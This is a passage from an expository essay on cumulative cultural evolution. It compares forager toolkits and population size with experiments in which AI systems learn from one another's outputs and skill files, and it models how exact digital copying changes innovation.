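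Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialization may explain the relationship between population size and technology. A large farming society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, whose extra practice may outweigh the smaller number of people learning each craft. Neither of the two studies that support the population hypothesis controlled for specialization, so their results do not show that Henrich's mechanism caused the relationship.

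Another possible reason is that food-producing populations may vary more in size. In Henrich's equation, a population of 275,000 has a large advantage over one of 1,000, but the advantage of 2,000 people over 1,000 would be hard to detect among the other differences between societies.

The relevant population may also be harder to measure among foragers. An island has a clear boundary, but a forager band on a continent may learn from many neighboring bands. This is Henrich and colleagues' main objection to the negative results.

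### Is census size a fair measure?

The comparisons use census size, the number of people in a society, but the effect the model predicts depends on how many people share information. Henrich and colleagues point out that these numbers can be very different when groups often meet. They cite research showing that the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay learn through broad networks. If ten bands of 100 people regularly exchange skills, a study that records each band's population as 100 could underestimate the number of people sharing information tenfold.

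Collard and colleagues reply that most of the census figures for foragers came from the same kinds of source as those for food producers, and that supporters of the population hypothesis accept the results for food producers. This shows that census figures can be good enough to reveal a relationship, but the same counting method may work well for settled villages and badly for bands that constantly exchange members.

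Collard and colleagues also reply that foragers tend to have more complex tools in less productive places. A hidden effect of population could explain this only if the true pools of learners were larger where food is scarcer. They consider that unlikely, because forager populations are usually denser in more productive environments.

That argument has some force, but population density is not the same as contact between groups. Foragers in poor environments may travel farther and keep in touch with more distant groups, partly because they might need help in a bad year. A sparse population could therefore have a large pool of learners. Researchers would have to measure these contacts before using them to explain the negative results, because otherwise the theory could be made to fit any result.

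The right correction also depends on how people learn. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* adapts a measure from genetics that describes how strongly chance affects a population. In its models, effective size can be much smaller than the census size when many people learn from one person, and it also depends on the shape of the social network. It differs from Henrich's *N*, which would still be 1,000 if 1,000 people all learned from one expert.

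Henrich and colleagues also reject their critics' evidence that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. They say the studies show that people learn from their parents first and later copy others who do better. Among the Aka of Central Africa, for example, people learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

### Populations and tools over longer periods

Powell and colleagues checked their account of when art, ornaments and complex tools became common by using genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density that Europe had at the start of the Upper Paleolithic, around 45,000 years ago. The timing matched fairly well in Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa, these practices also disappeared for a time between about 75,000 and 40,000 years ago, although estimated density stayed above the supposed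 threshold.

Later genetic estimates made the fit worse. Collard and colleagues report that, by these estimates, Africa's population was shrinking when the new practices first appeared there, and Europe's was at a historic low when the practices arrived there. Archaeologists have also used shellfish size as a clue to population size, because heavy collecting leaves fewer large shellfish. In South Africa, shellfish size did not change when complex behavior appeared sporadically during the Middle Stone Age.

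These findings weaken the case that population growth caused the change. They do not rule out an effect of contact, because neither genetic estimates nor shellfish sizes measure how often people learned from other groups. The evidence Powell and colleagues give for their account does not measure this either.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) compared the steps of making stone tools at different times. They used other primates' tools and stone toolmaking experiments to judge how complex tools could become without cumulative culture. Ancient techniques clearly exceeded that level only after about 600,000 years ago.

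This date is probably best treated as the latest by which accumulation began, because wood, hide and plant fiber rarely survive for so long and people could have accumulated skills in those materials earlier. The increase could reflect changes in intelligence, dexterity or what people needed tools for, as well as better copying. *Complexity and technological evolution* finds no dataset fully adequate for testing whether technology tends to become more complex, and lists early stone tools among the few historical sequences that record complexity.

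### Why field studies rarely measure fidelity

The eight comparisons counted each society's tools and did not measure how accurately people copied. The number of tools also depends on how many people could learn, how often they invented things and which tools they needed. A toolkit can shrink because people copy less accurately, or because a herd moves away and people stop making the weapons they used to hunt it.

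Archaeologists mostly find the work of people who learned a craft well enough to practice it. To estimate *p*, they would also need to know how many people tried and failed. To estimate Henrich's α and β, they would have to compare the work of many learners with that of the person each one copied. Two bone points from the same layer might be the work of a teacher and a pupil, or of strangers who lived centuries apart. Even if one maker copied the other, differences between the points could come from a different piece of bone, later resharpening or a deliberate change.

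Ethnographers can watch people learn, but they have more often recorded who taught whom than how closely the learner's work matched the teacher's. A difficult craft may take years to learn, and following it through several generations would take longer than a researcher's career. Henrich hoped in 2004 that experimental archaeologists would estimate α and β for different tools. In the meantime, researchers on both sides use a tool's number of parts as a proxy for how hard it is to copy. Henrich and colleagues note that if the number of parts is a bad measure, as their critics suggest, that undermines the negative studies too.

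Researchers might be able to infer copying errors from the variety of tools in a living population, much as Lachlan and colleagues did from sparrow songs. They would need independent evidence of how many teachers each person had and which differences were intentional. Otherwise, they could not distinguish a deliberate improvement to a harpoon from a copying error.

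## Experiments in which AI systems learn from one another

Students in the totem game inherited a perfect record of earlier recipes but still needed time to use it. AI systems that learn from one another face a similar limit, but they can pass on knowledge in more ways, some of which lose much more of it than others.

A developer can make an exact copy of a model's weights or of any file the model uses. One system can also write notes, code or instructions for another. The text arrives unchanged, but the system that reads it may misunderstand it, ignore part of it or be unable to act on it. A developer can also train a new model on an older model's output. That output is a sample of what the older model can produce, so the new model may never learn what the sample leaves out.

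Most studies examine the other two routes, because no experiment is needed to show that a duplicated file matches the original. Studies that duplicate weights mainly do so to carry earlier training forward. In *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), researchers trained simulated drivers in stages, with each stage starting from drivers trained in the one before. When they removed this inheritance, the best score fell from about 84 to 68. They warn against attributing the difference to inheritance alone, because drivers without it had only one stage of learning.

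### Models trained on other models' output

Training on a model's output can lose information. In an example from *RAG Collapse* (2026), someone rolls a fair die ten times and gets no twos, which happens about 16 percent of the time. A new die made to match those ten rolls can never produce a two, and neither can any later die modeled on it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term model collapse for the decline that occurs when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Rare outcomes disappear first because a limited sample is likely to miss them, much as a small population can lose a craft that few people know. They proved that in a simplified case, where each model fits its data perfectly but learns only from the previous model's output, the models must eventually produce the same single outcome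 forever.

The researchers also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, which they first fine-tuned, or trained further, on a standard set of real text. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the set, and the researchers trained the next generation on these continuations. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 115 to 34.

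Later generations that trained only on generated text got worse at predicting the real text, a decline reported as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", but they still did much better than the model had before fine-tuning. Some of their mistakes were strange. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the fifth generation continued with text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. In another condition, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, and performance declined only slightly. Those models made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

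In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new data on the internet usually add to old data instead of replacing them. They trained small language models on short children's stories and had each model write as many stories as the original collection contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation did worse on the test. When they added the new stories to all the old ones, later generations did as well as the first or better.

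The second group had more data to learn from, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried a growing collection containing only newly generated stories. Performance still declined, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit of keeping them did not depend on human authorship.

They explained the result with linear models, which fit straight-line relationships. If new data replace old data, every generation adds about as much random error as the first. If data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its errors shift the result a tenth as far. The error measure squares these shifts, so the tenth generation adds only a hundredth as much error as the first. In the intermediate case, where each dataset is entirely new but larger than the last, the tenth generation adds a tenth as much. The table shows the running totals, with the first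 generation's error set to 1.

| Generations | New data replace old | Growing dataset, all newly generated | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Only the last column has a limit, about 1.64. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained real image generators on faces, errors continued to grow slowly even with accumulated data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer in details such as glasses.

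Later papers disagreed about how well the remedy works. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that mixing real and generated data generally leaves a model worse off unless the generated share becomes vanishingly small. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that, in this line of analysis, as little as 0.1 percent generated data can stop a model from improving. These findings are compatible with the result for accumulated data, because errors can stop growing and still be larger than they would be with the same amount of real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as real data become a tiny share of the total. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions where collapse is arbitrarily fast.

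When the original data is kept, each new model learns both from its predecessors' imperfect output and from an exact copy of the data used to train the first model. Apprentices in a craft would have the same advantage if they could all study the first master's own work.

### Texts that drift as models retell them

A text can also change at every step when models rewrite it, even though no model is retrained. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps. At each step, a language model received a text, wrote a new one and passed it to another instance of the same model. The models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions, for a total of 1,800 chains.

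The researchers measured each text's length, toxicity, positivity and reading difficulty. They then fitted a line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeating the process moves any starting value toward the fixed point *I*/(1 − *s*). Suppose that *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2 for reading difficulty, so the fixed point is 10. A text with a difficulty of 20 would fall to 12 after one chain and 10.4 after a second, and a text that started at 5 would rise toward 10. Perez and colleagues call the fixed point an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − *s*, which is 0.8 here.

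Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased texts and strongest when they continued texts, and it was stronger for toxicity than for the other properties. The position of the attractor depended on the model. On average, texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

Results from a single step could also be misleading. When the instruction was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic texts than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. These are all older models, so the positions of their attractors are weak evidence about current ones. The straight-line method also finds only one attractor, so it poorly describes the results for positivity with both Llama models, which ended up in two separate clusters.

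Nothing in these chains favored better texts over worse ones. In experiments that do select for better results, this kind of drift can be mistaken for progress. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a game where they could donate to one another. The better-scoring half of each generation survived and advised newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5.

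Selection may have caused these changes, but the models might also have tended to write more or less cooperative strategies regardless of which agents survived. A control group in which survival does not depend on the score can separate the two explanations, and the market study added one.

### Generations that improve on their predecessors

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, asked whether a series of learners could do better than one learner with as much experience as the whole series. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Each new learner could watch a member of the previous generation, but the chance of seeing it fell steadily to zero, so learners had to act alone by the end. The best learner then became the example for the next generation.

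Generations of learners beat the single long-lived learner on all three tasks. The first task was to learn a sequence of digits by guessing. The second was to find goals in the right order on a grid while seeing only the squares just ahead. The third was to plan a short route through cities whose locations were at least partly hidden.

In one version of the experiment, every generation trained from scratch. On the digit task, a learner that had just one round of learning from predecessors did better than one that had trained alone for as long as five generations. The lone learner had settled too early on what worked at first. Resetting part of its network reduced this problem, so some of the benefit of generations came from starting afresh. Combining resets with generations worked better than using either alone.

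In the other version, every generation had the same trained weights but started with no memory of the current task. Cook and colleagues prepared these learners by letting them watch a demonstrator that knew the answer but made mistakes. If the demonstrator was too accurate, learners relied on it too much and later accumulated less. If it was too unreliable, they never learned to make use of others. This resembles the models in which some copying error helps a population by keeping people exploring.

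On the route task, learners that trained from scratch overtook the single learner after two generations but improved little afterward. The single learner had only as much experience as one line of descent, although each generation could have several members. Choosing the best member as the example may have contributed to the gains.

Language models can pass on advice instead of demonstrations. In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent played a computer game for only two lives and then wrote a message to its successor. Over ten generations, performance improved in eight of ten games, and agents had mastered the other two from the start. There were occasional setbacks in two of the eight, partly because a message could describe only one of several workable strategies and steer later agents away from the others. The researchers blame the reliance on a single teacher. Enquist and colleagues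 had already worked out the drawbacks of such reliance for people.

*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that groups of language models developed new languages and passed some of them on to agents that could not construct such languages alone. This nearly meets the definition of cumulative culture, but later agents would also have to improve the languages over many rounds.

### Building items from items

Each learner in Cook and colleagues' work worked on one skill. To study combination, researchers often use Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine items to make new ones. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) counts 720 items and 259,560 possible combinations, of which 3,452 (about one in 75) work.

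In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti, Risi and colleagues had groups of language models play the game and share information about what they did. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups whose members were all connected to each other all the time. *Divide and conquer* predicts something similar for people, because constant contact leads everyone to work on the same things. Nisioti and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier human and computational studies. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022) examined how network structure affects reinforcement-learning agents that share experience.

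*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses the same game but lets the rules for sharing change depending on how the group is doing. It scores a group by the number of different items its members have found, so a group can score well even if no member knows most of them.

Alchemy games are a limited model of research because their designers have already decided which combinations work. The recipes also reflect real-world relationships that appear in language models' training data, so a model that combines fire and water to get steam may be relying on that data rather than discovering the recipe.

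### Comparisons with agents that inherit nothing

Agents may improve over many rounds because more attempts give them more chances to find a good solution, rather than because of inheritance. Several studies from 2026 therefore include agents that always start from scratch.

In *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised a solution to a task. It either continued from the best version so far or went back to the original each time. Continuing raised accuracy on new examples by about 22 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, and by a similar amount across five tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5. On two of the seven tasks, the model already solved most cases without any feedback, so continuing from the best version could add little.

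*AgentGA* (2026) separates the benefit of inheritance from the benefit of fresh attempts. Its agents wrote code for competitions that people had also entered.

| How the agents worked | Average share of human competitors beaten |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long conversation | 61.20 percent |
| Repeated fresh starts, keeping the best solutions | 65.76 percent |
| The same, with agents inheriting earlier work | 71.13 percent |

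Nearly half of the improvement over a single agent came without inheritance. When the agents that started from scratch used their full budget, they reached 67.25 percent, which accounts for about three-fifths of the improvement. The increase across all three arrangements is statistically significant, but the increase from the second to the third is less certain.

Inherited work can also do harm if nobody checks it. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had four small language models solve mathematics problems. A solution entered their shared memory only if every other model judged it correct, and the models then trained on the stored solutions. They gained 8.8 to 18.9 points on average across four tests, and scored 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than with the best method for learning alone.

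The four models averaged 54.8 percent with the full method. Removing the shared memory lowered this to 49.6, and removing the training on stored solutions lowered it to 45.5. Without the checks by other models, the average was 37.8. The same models had averaged about 41.5 before this training, so learning from unchecked solutions made them worse. Mathematics is well suited to such checks because its answers are clearly right or wrong.

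Successful inheritance can reduce variety. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) followed populations of 12 written negotiating strategies for 40 generations. When a new strategy added another's text to its own, five to ten of the 12 agents ended up as duplicates. When a language model rewrote the combined strategies freely, only one to three did, but free rewriting had failed an earlier test of whether behavior passed from one strategy to another. Average scores rose with both methods, so a rising score did not show whether anything had been inherited.

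### Shared skills at equal cost

Language models can store what they learn in skill files, written instructions that a model reads before a task. These files can be copied exactly without retraining a model. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) found that skill files improved through one model's experience also helped five other models. Some weaker models with the improved files matched or beat stronger models with the original ones.

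A skill library can grow much larger than a model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides this limited space among skills, giving more to those it estimates are more useful. On two tests, it scored up to about ten percentage points higher than another method of improving skills. Even when skill files are copied exactly, models still have to read them, which is an acquisition cost like the one that limits learners in Mesoudi's model.

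Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, compared groups of language models that could copy from one another with groups that could not. They counted the tokens each agent used, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The count for an agent that discovered something included the tokens used in the search, while the count for those who copied it included only the tokens used to copy and use the discovery.

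In the first test, ten agents played 100 rounds of a game resembling a room of 25 slot machines, each with a different average payout. In the social groups, agents could see which machine another agent had just used and what it paid. A simple algorithm earned significantly more when it could watch others, so the information was useful. But three language models earned 30 to 52 percent less per token when they could watch others, although the drop was statistically clear only for GPT-OSS-20B.

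That model failed even though it usually copied good choices. In 93 percent of comparable cases, the copied machine paid more on average than the best one the agent had found alone, but the groups soon stopped trying other machines. Another model's agents sometimes used so many tokens deciding whom to watch that they had none left to play. Forcing agents to explore and reserving tokens for playing each fixed the intended problem, but neither made social groups reliably better than solo ones.

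In the second test, agents could revise skill files as well as copy them. Groups of five worked for 49 rounds on tasks with several instructions to follow, with six groups per condition. At equal token use, the social groups scored 0.14 percentage points higher than the solo groups with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only six groups, the GLM result is compatible with a benefit of about three points.

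Agents built on one another's work. By the end, more than half of GLM's skills and most of GPT-OSS's had passed from one agent to another and been revised further. But the five final skills in a GPT-OSS social group descended from only about one early revision, compared with nearly five in solo groups. For GLM, the final skills descended from an average of 2.3 early revisions in social groups and five in solo groups.

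The timing of copying also mattered. GLM agents that copied four times over the whole run finished 2.4 points higher than those that copied four times near the start, when their peers had often not improved anything yet. GLM groups that copied at random times also did slightly better than agents using a standard solo search method at equal cost. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be how these models decide when to learn from others. Jha and colleagues used two fairly inexpensive models in the second test, and stronger ones might decide better.

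### Agents that build on earlier research

In Schmidgall and Moor's *AgentRxiv* (2025), AI agents looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini to solve mathematics problems. They wrote 40 papers in succession and could read earlier ones. The best technique raised the model's score on a set of 500 problems from 70.2 percent to 78.2 percent. Agents that worked in isolation improved less. Three groups that worked in parallel and shared their papers improved faster, reaching about 79.8 percent, but used more computation.

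When researchers pick the best of many techniques by its score on a set of problems, that score will overstate how well the technique works. Schmidgall and Moor therefore tried the agents' best technique on other tests and with other models, where it brought an average improvement of 3.3 percent. The technique was useful, but much of its original gain did not carry over.

Later systems keep fuller records. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer assesses papers before other agents can cite them. *Agora* (2026) also keeps failed approaches and unverified claims. This might help later agents avoid repeating failures, which the record in the totem game could not prevent.

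*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents on a shared platform improved the best known results on 11 open mathematical problems. This work is much closer to real research than an alchemy game is. The total does not show how much sharing contributed, because the same agents might have found some of the results separately.

These problems are also scored automatically, so an agent soon learns whether an idea worked. A biologist may wait months for a result, and people may disagree about what it means. Experiments with instant scores can show that agents build on earlier results, but not how well agents would do when evidence is slow or ambiguous.

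A score can also be a poor guide to which idea deserves more work. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) traced families of training algorithms that AI agents had developed over 21 rounds, keeping the three most promising each time. In 26 of 50 comparisons between algorithms kept in the same round, the one with the lower score later had the better descendant. These comparisons included only algorithms that already looked promising, so they don't show that scores are useless. Of 33 choices that initially scored below a standard algorithm, 27 eventually led to one that beat it. A system that kept only the current leader would have discarded many of them.

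## What exact copying changes in the models

When an experiment with AI systems gives poor results, it is often hard to tell whether the cause is bad copying, narrow search or a bad choice of what to copy. In a mathematical model, one can set copying errors to zero, leave everything else unchanged and see which limit remains. The calculations here do this with the published equations. They are illustrations, not forecasts, because they use values that the original papers left out.

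In some models, the effect of exact copying is easy to work out because it meets any fidelity threshold. In the simulation behind *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which links brain size to social learning, both evolved under a wide range of conditions if social learning was already common and fidelity was above 85 percent. When most individuals began by learning alone, the threshold rose to nearly 100 percent. The interesting cases are models in which something besides fidelity can also be limiting.

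### When every attempt to learn succeeds

In Enquist and colleagues' model, *p* is the chance that an attempt to learn from a skilled person succeeds. At *p* = 1, the share of people with a skill no longer shrinks even if everyone has only one cultural parent, so maintaining the skill no longer requires several, at least in an infinitely large population.

Even with perfect copying, a skill can disappear from a real population by chance. Suppose that 50 of 100 adults can make arrows and each child copies one random adult perfectly. The number of arrow-makers drifts up and down until everyone has the skill or nobody does. This takes about 139 generations on average, according to a standard formula from population genetics, and the skill disappears half the time. A new skill that only its inventor has would have a 1 in 100 chance of reaching everyone.

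A second cultural parent makes the skill much more likely to survive. The inventor then passes it to two people on average, and the chance that it dies out is about 20 percent, compared with about 70 percent at *p* = 0.6.

An archive can remove the remaining risk. If learners can get an exact copy from a file, a skill survives even when nobody alive is using it. The file can be lost, but spare copies make that unlikely. If each of five copies has an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all five that year is one in ten billion. People still have to know the file exists and want what is in it.

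Copying one person exactly also differs from collecting what many people know. In Strimling and colleagues' model, each newcomer copies one person and then invents an average of μ new traits. A population of *N* people therefore invents an average of μ*N* traits per generation, the time it takes to replace everyone once. When copying is exact (*p* = 1), each of these traits has a 1 in *N* chance of eventually reaching everyone. The two effects of population size cancel, so the population permanently gains an average of only μ traits per generation, whatever its size.

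For example, with μ = 0.5, a population of 10,000 invents 5,000 traits per generation but permanently keeps only one every two generations. An archive that collected everyone's inventions would keep all 5,000. Most of the benefit of a large population therefore depends on collecting what different people have learned. Exact copying makes this easier but does not do it by itself.

### Keeping the best version

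In Henrich's equation, perfect copying means that both α, the typical shortfall, and β, the variation among learners, are zero. Every learner then becomes as good as the expert, and average skill never changes, regardless of population size. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* describes how researchers usually study innovation and faithful transmission as separate mechanisms. Henrich's equation combines them, so removing all copying errors also removes all improvements.

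Digital copying makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose every searcher starts with an exact copy of the best version so far and tries one change. The population then adopts the best result, or keeps the old version if every change made it worse. Here, α measures how much harm a typical change does, and β measures how much the results of different changes vary.

The table shows the average change per cycle. In the two middle columns, a typical change lowers quality a lot (α/β = 8). In the last column, the most common change leaves quality the same (α = 0).

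| Searchers | α/β = 8, old version not kept | α/β = 8, old version on file | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.82β | +0.03β | +5.2β |
| 1,000 | −0.52β | +0.31β | +7.5β |
| 10,000 | +1.79β | +1.80β | +9.8β |
| 1,000,000 | +6.39β | +6.39β | +14.4β |

Quality declines with 1,000 searchers and no file, as it did with 1,000 learners. A file keeps quality from falling in the 71 percent of cycles that bring no improvement, so Henrich's critical population size disappears. Even 100 searchers make progress, although they need about 30 cycles to raise quality by β.

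The file hardly matters with 10,000 or more searchers, because at least one of them beats the old version in nearly every cycle. In this model, exact storage therefore makes the most difference to small groups working on hard problems, the groups Henrich expected to lose their skills.

### What a million copies add

When α is zero, the gain per cycle is β(0.577 + ln *N*). A thousand searchers gain 7.5β and a million gain 14.4β, so a thousand times as many searchers make progress slightly less than twice as fast. Halving the cycle time doubles the rate of progress, because the same gain comes twice as often. A group of 1,000 would have to grow to about 1.8 million to match that.

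Adding searchers helps more when improvements are rare. In the table's third column, increasing the number of searchers from 100 to 1,000 raises progress about ninefold, because most cycles with 100 searchers produced nothing. Additional searchers help less when several of them find improvements in the same cycle and the population adopts only the best.

A thousand programmers who fix bugs in different parts of a program can keep all their fixes, so their total progress may rise in proportion to their number. Henrich's equation assumes that everyone copies one winner, so it gives a poor estimate of what searchers can achieve when their improvements are compatible.

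The logarithm also depends on assuming that results follow a Gumbel distribution. The next table shows how much progress per cycle increases under other assumptions when the number of searchers rises from 1,000 to a million. In the power law used here, results twice as large are one-eighth as common.

| How the results of changes vary | Progress per cycle is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Evenly between fixed limits, centered on no change | 1.002 |
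| Normal distribution | 1.5 |
| Gumbel distribution | 1.9 |
| Power law | 10 |

The top row fits a technology close to a limit. If code already uses half of what a chip can do, more searching can at most double its efficiency, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The bottom row fits a field in which one rare idea can be worth far more than all the others. Real research probably includes both types of problem, so no single figure for the value of a million copies would apply everywhere.

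### Total work and serial depth

Unlike in Henrich's equation, populations in Lewis and Laland's simulation create new traits even without copying errors. If the loss rate, r₄, is zero, the number of traits can only rise. But ten seed traits allow at most 1,023 lineages, one for each non-empty set of seeds (2^10 − 1). People can modify the traits in each lineage without limit, but they need a new seed to create more lineages.

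Putting all ten seeds into one trait takes nine combinations, since each combination joins two pieces into one. A single person who makes one combination per round needs nine rounds. Several people can do it in four:

1. They join the ten seeds into five pairs.
2. They join four of the pairs into two sets of four and leave one pair aside.
3. They join the two sets of four into a set of eight.
4. They add the remaining pair.

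The total work is nine combinations, but the serial depth is four. Two people need five rounds and three people need four, as would a thousand. With 1,000 seeds, the total work would rise to 999 combinations, but the serial depth only to ten.

Nine modifications that each depended on the last would still take nine rounds. In general, a project takes at least as long as its total work divided by the number of workers, and at least as long as its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Exact copying can add workers who already know everything they need, which reduces only the first of these minimum times.

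Lewis and Laland assume that every attempted combination works, but people may have to try many before one does. Ten seeds can form 45 pairs, and 45 copies of a searcher could try them all at once. More copies can therefore make a round of search much shorter, but not shorter than a single attempt.

Copies can also sometimes reduce serial depth by preparing for every possible result in advance. Suppose a researcher plans three tests in a row, each with two possible outcomes, and each outcome determines the next test. There is one possible first test, two possible second tests and four possible third tests. A team that ran all seven at once would finish in the time one test takes.

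Replacing ten successive tests with simultaneous ones would require 1,023 tests, and replacing 20 would require more than a million. This approach also works only if researchers can set up the later tests without anything the earlier ones produce. For example, a team can't test a new alloy in an engine before somebody has made the alloy.

### Testing takes resources and time

A population that never loses anything also needs another way to get rid of bad ideas. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, selection works only through loss, so a population with a loss rate of zero keeps every harmful modification it makes.

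People who keep an archive can solve this by choosing what to copy from it. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, experiments show that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough for improvements to accumulate, even when nobody understands why they work. But someone first has to find out which solutions succeed.

Suppose a laboratory has 50 test benches and each test takes a day. A thousand copies of a researcher each propose a change to the same design, so testing them all takes 20 days. Under Henrich's equation with α = 0, the best result is 7.5β better than the original. If the laboratory instead tests 50 proposals a day and starts each new day from the best design so far, it gains 4.5β per day, or 90β in 20 days. Both methods use 1,000 tests, but the second selects the best design 20 times instead of once.

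The difference is so large because the equation assumes that improvements never get harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) drops this assumption in a model of AI systems that help develop their successors. The model's "frontier hardness" measures how much less productive research becomes as capability advances. The model also includes a delay, a form of cycle time, between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity.

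Tests can also rank designs wrongly. If measurement errors vary as much as the true differences between designs, and both are normally distributed, choosing the design that scores best yields about 71 percent of the gain that perfect tests would. Exact copying then spreads the chosen design accurately, whether or not it was the best one.

Some tests take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a research cycle has nine days of work that copies can share and one day of waiting for an experiment. Even unlimited copies could only reduce the ten days to just over one. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the AI company Anthropic acknowledges that even an AI that improves itself could not speed up learning what a drug does over decades of use.

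### Learning what another copy has found

Exact copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge but then have different experiences. If a thousand copies each learn something different and the developer replaces them all with copies of the best one, what the other 999 learned is lost.

The copies could write down what they learned. If each of a thousand copies wrote a 2,000-token note per cycle, each would have to read two million tokens to catch up, and together they would read two billion. The amount each copy must read therefore grows with the number of copies.

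This effort can be small when knowledge is already in a usable form. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to scoring near the maximum 15 months later. But running someone else's code is easier than learning which of a thousand notes matter for the next experiment.

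People cannot copy an AI model's knowledge directly into their own heads. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann et al., 2025) reports, from an experiment and a simulation, that strategies discovered by machines can last in human populations only if people can learn them and pass them on without too much difficulty, and can recognize that they work better. The models of imperfect human learning therefore still apply to knowledge that people have to use or check.

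### When all the copies have the same blind spots

Henrich's equation treats every searcher's result as an independent draw. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may tend to have the same ideas. If searchers' results are normally distributed and the results of any two copies have a correlation of 0.75, the best of a million copies would do about as well as the best of 80 independent searchers.

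Exact copies of a model share its blind spots. Suppose three in ten independently trained models would think of a particular approach to a problem. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten such models will think of it, but only a 30 percent chance that any of 10,000 copies of a single model will. Developers can vary the copies' instructions, data or random choices, but this helps only if some of those differences lead to the missing idea.

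#### Too little mutation in the Eigen model

A related problem arises in the quasispecies model, or Eigen model, which Andersson adapted from biology. It is best known for the error catastrophe, in which copying errors are so frequent that the fastest-replicating variant is no longer the most common. In *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model*, Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025) found that errors can also be too rare, which they call a fidelity catastrophe.

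One variant can take over a finite population even if it isn't the fastest to replicate, because births and deaths are partly random. If a variant becomes more common by chance, accurate copying makes most of its offspring the same variant, so it can become more common still. Once it has taken over, births and deaths no longer change the mix until a new mutant appears and happens to take over in the same way.

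Crosato and colleagues calculated how large a population must be to avoid this. If there are *m* variants and a share *f* of all copies are exact, the required size is

N = (m − 1)(b(2f − 1) + sf + d) / (2b(1 − f))

Here, *b* is the usual birth rate, *s* is the extra birth rate of the best variant and *d* is the death rate. With three variants and *b* = 1, *s* = 4 and *d* = 0.5, the population must have more than 49 members if 90 percent of copies are exact, more than 544 if 99 percent are, and more than about 5,500 if 99.9 percent are. The required size grows without limit as *f* approaches 1.

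Crosato and colleagues also found that when there are far more possible variants than individuals, almost no error rate avoids both catastrophes. Most real genomes would meet this condition, since the number of possible sequences is enormous. But many mutations have no effect on an organism, so far fewer variants differ in their effects. They list this as a limitation, along with their assumption that one variant is better and all others are equally good.

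The formula also shows only that switching can happen, not how often. If the best variant has a large advantage, it might dominate for an extremely long time. The simulation that showed clear switching had only 100 genomes, and its best variant replicated just 0.16 percent faster than the others, an advantage too small to have much effect in a population of that size.

The analogy with AI holds only partly. In both cases, exact copying can leave a whole population with one version, and nothing better can replace it unless alternatives appear. But copying errors are the only source of variation in the Eigen model. AI developers can copy a model exactly and also create different versions on purpose, compare them and restore an old version from storage. Exact copying would keep them stuck with an inferior version only if they explored too little or had no good way to tell which version was better.

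### The case for copyable researchers

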